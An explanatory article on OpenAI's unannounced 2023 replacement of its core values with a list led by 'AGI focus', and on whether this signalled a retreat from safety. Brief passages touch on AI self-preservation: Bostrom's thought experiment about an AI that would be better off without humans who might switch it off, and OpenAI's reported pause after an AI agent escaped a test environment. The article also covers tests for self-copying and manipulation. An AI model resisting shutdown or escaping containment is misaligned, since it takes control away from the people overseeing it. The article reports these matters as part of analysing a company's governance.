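# OpenAI's 2023 change of its core values to put "AGI focus" first

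## What Semafor reported and when the page changed

In early autumn 2023, OpenAI replaced the "core values" on its careers page. The earlier list had six entries: Audacious, Thoughtful, Unpretentious, Impact-driven, Collaborative and Growth-oriented. The new one had five: AGI focus, Intense and scrappy, Scale, Make something people love, and Team spirit. OpenAI did not announce the change. It became public on 12 October 2023, when Louise Matsakis (2023) reported it on the news site Semafor in *OpenAI has quietly changed its ‘core values’*.

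AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. OpenAI had said for years that it aimed to build AGI, although it has defined the term in several ways. The 2023 change put this existing goal at the top of the list of what the company expected of staff and applicants.

### OpenAI in autumn 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit,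 whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could own stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

That was still the arrangement in October 2023. The business had changed a good deal more. In 2019 OpenAI had around 100 staff and reported that it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, ten months before the careers page changed, and by then OpenAI was a company with a famous product and a chief executive, Altman, whose remarks made news. In November 2023, the month after Semafor's story, the nonprofit's board used its power over the company and briefly removed Altman. Since then, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), questions about how the firm is governed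 have hung over his efforts to raise billions of dollars. (The capped-profit form has since gone. As OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, still under the nonprofit's control.)

The term AGI also came to have legal consequences. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, as of September 2025 OpenAI's board could determine when the company had reached AGI. At that point, the existing licences that let Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, use OpenAI's technology would end.

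### The Charter and the careers page

Two OpenAI texts come up repeatedly in discussion of the change, and they are of very different kinds.

The Charter is OpenAI's statement of the principles by which it would pursue AGI. It dates from April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it as new on April 10. The Charter says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It then sets out commitments under four headings. Under the first, on sharing the benefits, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and says its primary duty is to humanity. Under the second, on long-term safety, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping another project if that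 project shares its concern for safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Under the third heading, technical leadership, OpenAI argues that it has to be at the front of AI research because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society. Under the last, cooperation with other institutions, it warns that safety and security concerns will probably lead it to publish less of its research in future.

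When OpenAI set up its capped-profit arm, it made advancing the Charter's aims the arm's first obligation. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this obligation came before their own financial stake. In 2023 the Charter was the document that set out OpenAI's purpose. A newer statement by the chief executive, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), now exists alongside it.

The careers page was recruitment material. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores dated copies of web pages, captured the page, titled *Join us in shaping the future of technology*, on 18 March 2023. The page opens with an invitation to "curious minds", then lists the six values, each with a one-sentence explanation, followed by staff benefits such as health insurance, 20 weeks of paid parental leave and freshly baked cookies. Companies publish lists of values to show applicants what conduct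 they prize and to attract people who will fit in. OpenAI kept the same layout after the change. OpenAI's *Core values*, an undated copy of the recruiting text, lists the five new values above the same benefits.

AGI had appeared on the careers page before, but outside the list of values. In a capture from 31 October 2022, OpenAI told applicants that its mission was to build "safe artificial general intelligence (AGI)" for the benefit of all. By 14 January 2023 the opening lines referred only to "safe and beneficial AI", and the March version was similar. The page's wording changed a fair amount, while the Charter's definition of the mission stayed the same.

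### What Matsakis found

Matsakis's short article rests on one comparison, between OpenAI's careers page at the time of writing and the Internet Archive's capture of it from 25 September 2023. The capture listed the six earlier values, and the live page listed the five new ones. She quoted a line from the "AGI focus" entry: "Anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope." None of the six earlier headings remained, so she could write that OpenAI had revised all of its values.

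For context, she gave Altman's description of AGI as roughly a median human whom one could hire as a co-worker. She also noted that OpenAI had wanted to build AGI for years, citing the definition in its 2018 Charter, which she called "a mission statement". Her only interpretation was that the new list put more emphasis on AGI, which is hard to dispute, since the term was absent from the old list and came first in the new one.

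Semafor did not give a reason for the change, say that OpenAI had become less careful about safety, or connect the new list with any decision about products, staff or research. Other writers offered such interpretations, which need evidence beyond Semafor's story.

Two other outlets also found that the text had changed. Business2Community, like Semafor, compared the live page with the 25 September capture, going through the lists value by value. Analytics India Magazine compared the new page with an archived copy less than a month old and found the same two sets of headings. Together with OpenAI's own copy of the new list, these comparisons show beyond reasonable doubt that the text changed, but not on exactly which day.

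### Dating the change

Each Internet Archive capture shows a page at one moment and is timestamped to the second, but the archive does not record changes between captures. Dating an edit therefore means finding the last capture with the old text and the first with the new.

The last capture known to show the earlier list is from 25 September. Matsakis's is the first confirmed sighting of the 2023 list, and she must have seen it by 2:59pm Eastern time on 12 October, when Semafor published her story. OpenAI therefore made the change within a period of at most 17 days. The period may be shorter, since a reporter normally sees a page some hours or days before the story about it appears. Matsakis wrote only that the revision had happened "in recent weeks".

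Two other reports give different dates. In *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its "Core Values" With Completely Different Ones*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai writes that the earlier list was on the page "as recently as September 21". She credits Semafor, which gives the date as the 25th, so the difference is most likely a slip. Even if she had looked at a separate capture, the earlier list could have been on the page on both dates, and the later sighting would still set the earliest possible date for the change.

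According to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’*, the values changed "between 25 September and 16 October". The newspaper relied on the Internet Archive for its dates, and 16 October is probably the day of the later capture it consulted, or the day its reporter looked at the live page. In either case, the new list was up that day, and Semafor had already found it there four days earlier. The Independent's range contains all of Semafor's, so both can be right, but Semafor's is more informative because it is narrower.

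No capture from between 25 September and 12 October has been found that would narrow the window. The page could also have been edited more than once in those 17 days, for instance if a draft of the new list appeared briefly before the version Matsakis saw.

The earlier list was on OpenAI's careers page by 31 October 2022, so it lasted for almost eleven months and possibly much longer. OpenAI made small edits in that time. The fourth value was still "Pragmatic & Impact-Driven" in the capture of 14 January 2023, but by 18 March OpenAI had removed "Pragmatic" and slightly shortened a few of the explanatory sentences. The substance of the list stayed the same until the autumn, when OpenAI discarded every heading.

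### OpenAI's response

Three outlets reported contacting OpenAI, though they did not all ask about the same thing. Matsakis wrote that the company "did not immediately return a request for comment", a standard phrase that means only that no answer had arrived by publication, not that OpenAI refused to give one. The Independent asked the most direct question, whether the new values signalled a shift in the company's direction, and its article contains no reply. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI to explain the difference between two of Altman's descriptions of AGI, one of which set a much higher bar than the other, so even a full answer might not have explained why the list of values changed.

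TechRound, a British site that covers start-ups, wrote that OpenAI "has not publicly clarified the reasons behind these changes". Its article does not mention asking the company and closely follows the earlier coverage, so it adds little independent evidence. The Independent also credits Business Insider with spotting the change first. No copy of that story has turned up, so it is unclear whether it came out before Semafor's, or whether OpenAI gave Business Insider an answer it gave nobody else.

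OpenAI's leaders spoke publicly about AGI in these weeks. In September Altman posted on Reddit that the company had achieved AGI "internally", then said it was a joke. On 17 October, five days after Semafor's story, the columnist Joanna Stern interviewed him and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, on stage at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference in California. Stern came close to asking about the new values. In her account, published in OODA Loop's *3 ways tomorrow's AI will differ from today's chatbots* (2023), she recalls asking Altman why AGI was the goal. He answered that it would be "the best tool humanity has yet created" and that people would use it to solve problems they could not solve now. Neither he nor Murati would commit to a date for AGI, beyond a suggestion that it might come within ten years.

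That explains why OpenAI wanted AGI, and Altman could have said much the same in 2018. It does not explain why the company rewrote its careers page in the autumn of 2023, or why it dropped "Thoughtful" and the other headings. Rachyl Jones (2023) covered the same session for Fortune in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, concentrating on creativity, jobs and the misuse of ChatGPT. The summary of the Wall Street Journal's podcast of the event, *Tech Live 2023* (2023), mentions AGI and future GPT models. None of these accounts refers to the list of values. They are selective, so Altman or Murati may have made a passing remark about it that the journalists did not think worth reporting.

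OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained the change in the three years since. It may have given its staff an explanation internally, but outsiders have only the old and new lists to go on.

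## The old and new values compared line by line

The table lists both sets of values in OpenAI's original order, so entries in the same row do not necessarily correspond. The earlier list uses OpenAI's wording from March 2023. That wording probably stayed in place until the list was replaced, because Business2Community quotes "bold bets", a phrase from the March version, in its comparison with the capture of 25 September.

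| Earlier value | OpenAI's explanation | 2023 value | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audacious | OpenAI makes "bold bets" and is not afraid to "go against established norms" | AGI focus | OpenAI is committed to "safe, beneficial AGI" with a massive positive impact on humanity's future; anything that doesn't help is "out of scope" |
| Thoughtful | "We thoroughly consider the consequences of our work and welcome diversity of thought" | Intense and scrappy | Exceptional results take urgency and hard work, "often on unglamorous stuff"; "Be unpretentious and do what works"; find the best ideas wherever they come from |
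| Unpretentious | "Boring work" does not put staff off, and they feel no need to prove their ideas are the best | Scale | Scale in models, systems, people, processes and ambitions "is magic"; "When in doubt, scale it up" |
| Impact-driven | OpenAI's builders "care deeply about real-world implications and applications" | Make something people love | Technology and products should have a "transformatively positive effect on people's lives" |
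| Collaborative | "Our biggest advances grow from work done across multiple teams" | Team spirit | "Our biggest advances, and differentiation" come from collaboration; teams differ, but their goals must stay "perfectly aligned"; "Nothing is someone else's problem" |
| Growth-oriented | OpenAI believes in feedback and encourages "continuous learning and growth" | (no sixth value) | |

The lists differ in grammar as well as content. Every heading in the earlier list is an adjective that could describe a person, and every sentence under the headings describes the company ("We make", "We believe"). Several sentences in the 2023 list are instructions (be unpretentious, find the best ideas, scale it up). An applicant could learn what sort of colleague OpenAI wanted from the earlier list, and could also learn what to work on from the new one.

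### What became of the six earlier values

OpenAI replaced "Collaborative" with "Team spirit" but kept the opening words, "Our biggest advances". It added that collaboration produces "differentiation", a business term for standing out from competitors. It also conceded that its teams had "increasingly different identities and priorities", which presumably explains the new demand for aligned goals. With the line "Nothing is someone else's problem", OpenAI asked staff to take responsibility beyond their own jobs, which the earlier entry did not.

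The new list dropped "Unpretentious" as a heading but kept most of its content. The word moved into the text under "Intense and scrappy", where "boring work" became "unglamorous stuff". The statement that staff had no need to prove that their ideas were the best became an instruction to look for the best ideas anywhere.

"Impact-driven" survives in part. Its interest in applications moved to "Make something people love", and Business2Community places it there too. OpenAI dropped the word "implications", which can be bad as well as good, and wrote instead that its products should have a positive effect. Business2Community read the change as a move from an objective measure of impact to a subjective one, users' affection. That reading fits the new heading better than the sentence under it, which is about people's lives rather than their feelings about a product.

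The same article pairs "Audacious" with "AGI focus", perhaps because each came first in its list. Building AGI is a bold bet, but the match is loose because an audacious company can make many bold bets and "AGI focus" allows only one. "Scale" keeps some of the old value by calling for larger ambitions. Nothing in the new list replaces the willingness to go against established norms, which was the earlier list's most open encouragement of risk.

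"Growth-oriented" was about people learning from feedback, while "Scale" is about size, though the headings sound similar. OpenAI included "ourselves" among the things to scale, which might mean personal development or hiring, but it no longer mentioned feedback or learning.

Under "Thoughtful," OpenAI had asked employees to consider the consequences of their work and to welcome diversity of thought. The new line about finding ideas wherever they come from faintly echoes the second request, but the first has no evident successor. Business2Community found "traces of thoughtfulness" in the commitment to safe AGI and in the aim of making products people love, but both describe outcomes OpenAI hoped for. An employee could share those hopes without considering what their current project might do. The wording alone cannot show whether the omission reflected any change in OpenAI's conduct.

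The headline of Al-Sibai's article therefore went too far in calling the new values "completely different". OpenAI also kept looking for some of the qualities it had removed from the list. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) advised applicants to demonstrate a "growth mindset" and told them that building responsible AI required curiosity about "the ethical implications of their work". In its undated *Interview guide*, the company seeks people with "diverse perspectives" who want to build safe AGI "collaboratively".

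### What OpenAI added

Unlike the six earlier entries, "AGI focus" rules something out: "Anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope." How much it rules out depends on what "that" refers to. In Matsakis's story, the quoted sentence comes straight after the heading "AGI focus", so a reader would naturally take "that" to mean AGI. On the careers page, it came after a sentence committing OpenAI to "safe, beneficial AGI". The full entry therefore puts safety research in scope, and an unsafe AGI would fail to meet the goal. Al-Sibai quoted both sentences at the very end of her article, but the headlines about the change didn't mention safety.

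The two adjectives gave staff little guidance, however, because OpenAI set no standard for "safe" and did not tell them what to do if the safer way of building AGI was also slower.

The new list also added urgency. The earlier list didn't mention pace, and its only remark about effort concerned boring work. OpenAI softened the demand slightly by writing that everything "(that we choose to do)" is important, which suggests it wanted to take on fewer things and push them harder.

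OpenAI pursued scale before it named "Scale" as a value. The executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* (2025) that the company "pushed on scale" when many people expected AI models to hit hard limits soon. When Altman ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, he also "preached a gospel of ambition, insularity, and scale", according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023).

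"When in doubt, scale it up" is reasonable advice for a researcher who is unsure whether a method works and can try it with a larger model. Business2Community considered the phrase risky because it could also encourage people to press ahead despite uncertainty in a field that needs precision and ethical care. OpenAI did not specify which doubts it meant. If it meant doubts about safety too, the rule is hard to reconcile with *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI blog post that Altman had written seven months earlier, in February 2023. He wrote that the company was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to AGI, and that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models.

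The remaining value, "Make something people love", can conflict with "AGI focus", since people may love a product that does nothing to bring AGI closer. OpenAI described this conflict in 2019, when it explained why it would license technology to Microsoft. It wrote that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage.

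By 2023 OpenAI had an argument for why products and AGI belonged together. Altman's February post presents releasing successive systems as the best way to prepare for AGI, because the company learns from real use and society gets time to adjust. Products also help pay for computing power. But if learning and income both count as helping with AGI, it is hard to think of a successful product that the rule would put out of scope.

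Simo describes a stricter practice, in which products are "steps along the journey to achieving AGI" and staff often debate whether even a very popular one would distract from the mission. Simo wrote this two years after OpenAI changed the list and only four months after joining, so it is weak evidence of what the company meant in 2023. It does suggest that the two aims conflicted often enough for people to argue about them.

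### Earlier edits, and AGI as an old goal

The wording of the six values was the same in October 2022 and January 2023. By March, OpenAI had made small edits. It removed "Pragmatic", and changed "big bets" to "bold bets" and "heterogeneity of thought" to "diversity of thought". It also changed "Many of our biggest advances" to "Our biggest advances", which makes a slightly stronger claim for teamwork.

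Mirror sites preserve the October, January and March versions in copies that show the Internet Archive's address and timestamp at the top. Anyone could alter a mirror, but the job board Rise has its own copy of the earlier list, which matches the March version word for word.

OpenAI also removed AGI from the page in stages. By January 2023 the introduction no longer included the mission of safe AGI that it had stated in October, but a diversity statement further down still referred to "general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits all of humanity". By March, that sentence mentioned only "AI". The new list, with AGI at the top, therefore looks much more abrupt when compared with the March page than with the page from a year earlier.

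AGI was new to OpenAI's list of values in autumn 2023, but outside the careers page the company had continued to name it as its purpose. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, described the company in 2019 as attempting "to build safe AGI and distribute its benefits". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company's About page, opens with the AGI mission, though a careers notice further down mentions only "safe and beneficial AI".

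### Which AGI?

"Out of scope" is a project management term, and people can apply it only if they know what the project is. Here the project was AGI, and in 2023 OpenAI and its chief executive used at least three definitions of it.

Under OpenAI's Charter, systems count as AGI if they are highly autonomous and do better than people at most work that has economic value. In the February 2023 post, OpenAI defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition mentions neither work nor autonomy, so a system that only answered questions might qualify. Altman's definition, the "median human that you could hire as a co-worker", is the easiest of the three to meet. Half of all people are better than the median, so an AI could meet it and still be worse than most of the people who do a given job for a living.

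In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, two qualities that the term “AGI” combines. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. All three of OpenAI's definitions require breadth. They differ on how good the system has to be and whether to measure that by paid work or by intelligence.

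Altman seems to have used two inconsistent definitions of AGI side by side, so staff could not simply have followed the latest one. In a February 2023 blog post he defined AGI as smarter than humans. He had already given the median-human definition in an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, according to an automated summary, Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The notes to Greylock's rebroadcast, *OpenAI's Sam Altman AI for the Next Era*, date that interview to August 2022, six months before the blog post. Al-Sibai noticed the inconsistency in October 2023 but got the order wrong, writing that Altman had "downgraded" AGI to a median co-worker by September, when the New York Magazine profile appeared. The profile uses the line only as an example of how Altman talks.

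OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft also define AGI. The 2019 agreement became public in 2026 as a court exhibit, and Willison's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition. It matches the Charter's, except that it says "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems". A collection of specialised programs might therefore satisfy the Charter, while the contract appears to require a single program that can do it all. Willison also cites a report by The Information on a 2023 agreement between the two companies, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

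Since then OpenAI's leaders have largely given up on defining AGI. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that they would rather "define what that means" when the time comes than find a definition of AGI to please everyone. Altman's 2026 principles name AGI in the mission but do not define it. He has also called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

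Under the 2023 list, the choice of definition could decide whether a project like Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was in scope. According to Simo, Sora started as a way to understand physics, so that AI could be more effective in the physical world. In the Hoffman interview, Altman had in mind a remote co-worker, who does everything through a screen and seldom needs to know how a glass falls or a liquid pours. Sora's original research would probably be out of scope by that definition. It would be in scope if AGI means systems generally smarter than humans, because a grasp of the physical world is a large part of human intelligence.

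The Charter's definition gives no clear answer. Plenty of paid work is physical, but AGI has to outperform people only at "most" of it, and whether desk work amounts to most depends on how one values different jobs. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Sydney, made the same objection in Information Age, where she said that what counts as economically valuable varies with wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Under the $100 billion test in the 2023 contract, the physics would hardly matter, and the team would have done better to propose the consumer video app that OpenAI later built on Sora.

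## Whether the change showed caution giving way to speed

In its blog post *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The company thought such AI might arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way of controlling it. About three months later, OpenAI dropped "Thoughtful", the value under which it had asked staff to consider the consequences of their work. In the new values it presented to job applicants, it called for urgency and for scaling up when in doubt.

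The change can be seen as caution giving way to speed even if nobody at OpenAI decided to be careless. A short list of values has room for only a few priorities, and OpenAI gave two of its five places to effort and scale and none to foresight, while publicly warning that AI could lead to catastrophe.

### Who made the argument in October 2023

Almost nobody said outright at the time that the change showed caution giving way to speed. Business2Community came closest. It called "When in doubt, scale it up" risky and said that the phrase, together with "Intense and scrappy", suggested "a sense of urgency at all costs", possibly because OpenAI wanted to be the first to build AGI. But the same article concluded that the company was trying to balance speed against safety and had not lost sight of either.

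The Independent implied that caution had given way to speed, but did not say so directly. Its headline contrasted "thoughtful" with "scrappy", and the article followed the new values with warnings that AGI could destabilise the economy or threaten human existence. It described a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI realises that it would be better off without humans, because they might switch it off. But the newspaper also reported that OpenAI had consistently called for a careful approach, and it left the company to say whether its direction had changed.

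Al-Sibai called the list "corporate blather" and asked whether values that a company could replace so easily had ever been core values. If the old values had never guided anyone, replacing them is much weaker evidence that caution gave way to speed. Still, she thought the new list revealed a "single-minded focus" on AGI. Analytics India Magazine objected mainly to the secrecy of the edit.

### Safety work from the same months

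The first of the new values commits OpenAI to "safe" AGI, but a company can write that without acting on it. The two safety teams OpenAI announced in 2023 are better evidence of caution.

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The usual training methods rely on people judging a system's answers, so they will stop working once the system's knowledge far exceeds that of its judges. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on vast computing power to work out how to align more capable successors. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check that its tests detected the misbehavior.

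OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". That wording limited the promise to what OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the same amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. The plan also complicates the criticism of "Scale" as a value, because OpenAI's best idea for making superintelligence safe depended on scaling up too.

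OpenAI created the second team, Preparedness, after it adopted the new values. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI creates new team to assess AI risks* (2023) covered it on 30 October, 18 days after Semafor's story. Aleksander Madry of MIT would lead the team, which would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulate individuals, or copy themselves without human help. OpenAI also promised a policy setting out protective measures and who was accountable for them, and it kept that promise within two months. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported the publication of a 27-page "preparedness framework" on 18 December.

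OpenAI had an outside reason to announce its Preparedness team when it did. Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and OpenAI's paper for the summit described the team and repeated the 20% pledge. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of the company's internal priorities than it would have been without the summit.

Some readers doubted that the Preparedness team would have any power. An OpenAI employee posting as leopold advertised the team's vacancies on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI catastrophe. One commenter asked whether senior managers would stop AGI research if the team concluded that stopping was safest, and suggested that the team might be "safety-washing" if they wouldn't. The commenter later complained of getting no answer. Another user replied that paying people to study the risks was good in itself,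 and that a single company could not end the race by dropping out.

The two teams are strong evidence that OpenAI had not lost interest in safety by October 2023. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that OpenAI left caution to specialists and asked everyone else to go faster. If that claim is right, much depends on whether the specialists got the resources and influence they needed.

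### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, five weeks after Semafor's story, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. The reason OpenAI (2023) announced had no obvious link to speed. The board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for directors to do their job. The directors restated their commitment to the mission and the Charter but mentioned no unsafe product or dispute about pace. Staff directed most of their anger at the board, and Altman was back within days.

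Later reporting raised the issue of safety. The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) covers the crisis, and Big Think summarises her explanation as an ideological rift over money. Altman's side believed that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, while the other side feared that private capital would interfere with AGI's purpose. Neither side disputed the goal of AGI that benefits humanity, so both could presumably have accepted "AGI focus" as a value.

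Hao also reported doubts about Altman himself. According to her article in The Atlantic, quoted in Fortune (2025), Mira Murati told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman "leading us to AGI". Sutskever, who sat on the board and voted for the dismissal, did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button".

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and others, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The directors' allegations included that Altman had deceived them about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. If he did, candour and safety were hard to separate, because a board that could not trust its chief executive could not judge how careful the company was being.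 Outsiders can do little to check the allegations, because the independent inquiry into them produced no written report.

The dismissal therefore supports the view that some of OpenAI's leaders were worried about safety in autumn 2023. But their reported worries were about Altman's honesty and the company's financing, and some were long-standing. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former research chief, left in 2020 and co-founded a rival, Anthropic. His notes, which the New Yorker also used, record complaints about Altman from years before OpenAI had a value called "AGI focus".

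### What happened to the promised computing power

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time". OpenAI then disbanded Superalignment and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams.

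Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Four days after Leike resigned, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published accounts from six anonymous people familiar with the team. All six said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to the article, the team got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds.

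One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with most of the rest in the fourth. In principle, OpenAI could still have met the pledge after a slow start if it had not closed the team after ten months. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the amount at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

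This is the most damaging evidence against OpenAI in the sequence, because the company had publicly promised a specific amount. Lawfare drew the strongest conclusion, that OpenAI was apparently "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". But the timing of the shortage does not fit the values change well, because none of Kahn's six sources dated its start or worsening to October, when OpenAI changed the list. Five said that the shortage got worse after the November crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth said that the shortage had existed since the team began in July.

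The evidence about Murati is also mixed. She reportedly doubted that Altman was fit to lead the company to AGI, but Kahn's sources named her among the executives involved in refusing the team's requests.

Leike's complaint also differs from the fear that the new values provoked in October 2023, which was that OpenAI would rush to AGI. He blamed "shiny products", which have more to do with the value "Make something people love". Taken literally, "AGI focus" could have been an employee's argument against a product launch. Leike could also have cited it to ask for more chips, since it made *safe* AGI the goal, though there is no record of anyone trying either.

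Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X. They wanted the company to "keep elevating" its safety work and promised "careful consideration at every step", which is close in meaning to "Thoughtful", one of the values OpenAI had removed. They also described a change in the kind of safety work OpenAI did, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making much more powerful ones safe. People who think the theoretical problems are the serious ones would still call that a retreat.

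### The departures of 2024

In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 until that April. He said that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he could not speak for all of them. He also described growing pressure from the communications and lobbying staff over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

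The estimate is one employee's count, made after he had left, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of existing models. In May OpenAI had set up a committee to advise on safety and security, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, an AI security specialist, to its board. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

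Some people would not count these departures as a loss of caution. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the threat from AGI overhyped and AGI itself decades away, which would make moving staff to present-day harms sensible. OpenAI could not easily make that argument, because it had itself warned of extinction and suggested that superintelligence might come this decade.

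Kokotajlo said he began to worry about OpenAI's culture, and to think about leaving, before the board crisis of November 2023. At least one safety-minded employee was therefore uneasy around the time OpenAI adopted the new list of values, or earlier. Kokotajlo talked to Goldman about publishing, lobbying and the concentration of power in Altman and Brockman, but did not mention the list.

By 2026 critics inside the company had apparently grown more pessimistic. Insiders told the New Yorker that the Charter no longer guided OpenAI's behaviour, according to Tech Brew. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or permanent loss of control, a company representative replied: "That's not, like, a thing." Altman himself said that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety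 projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". (OpenAI had also removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings by then, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

### Employees with a better opinion

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that he thought the company did more safety work than its online critics suggested. Most of it concerned practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer people worked on theoretical dangers such as AI seeking power. He regretted that much of the research stayed unpublished, which may partly explain why outsiders underestimated it.

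French-Owen's account and Kokotajlo's are compatible. OpenAI could lose half of its AGI safety researchers and still employ many people to stop ChatGPT from helping with weapons. That is roughly the shift Altman and Brockman had announced in their reply to Leike. French-Owen also confirmed that the company moves fast, writing, as quoted by Gizmodo, that OpenAI "changes direction on a dime" and "goes all in" once it has picked one.

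French-Owen is not a good witness to a change in 2023, though. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, notes that he worked there for just over a year, while the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000. He probably arrived around the time OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, so he was never there when "Thoughtful" was one of its core values.

Simo used the discarded word "thoughtful" when she called the research culture "deeply thoughtful, curious, and principled". She wrote that safety was "everyone's job" at OpenAI, whereas other companies left it to a separate team that checked products just before launch. In the same post she described a pace on "another level entirely" from the fast-moving companies she had known. A senior executive writing for the company's tenth birthday was unlikely to say anything else about safety, but her post is a reminder that people inside OpenAI did not necessarily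 see thoughtfulness and speed as opposites.

OpenAI's leaders have since publicly argued for restraint. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. OpenAI's post also says that the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. The pause is a stronger sign of caution than the proposal because, by OpenAI's account, it came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed and remarked that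 Altman was well placed to act on the problem himself.

### Whether the values caused any of it

OpenAI had other reasons to speed up, although the new list can look like an early warning because most of these events came after it. ChatGPT had given the company an enormous product to run, and it needed money for computing power. Those pressures could have produced both the new values and the later neglect of Superalignment, without one causing the other. The November crisis then removed directors and a chief scientist who cared about AGI safety, which alone might explain much of what followed.

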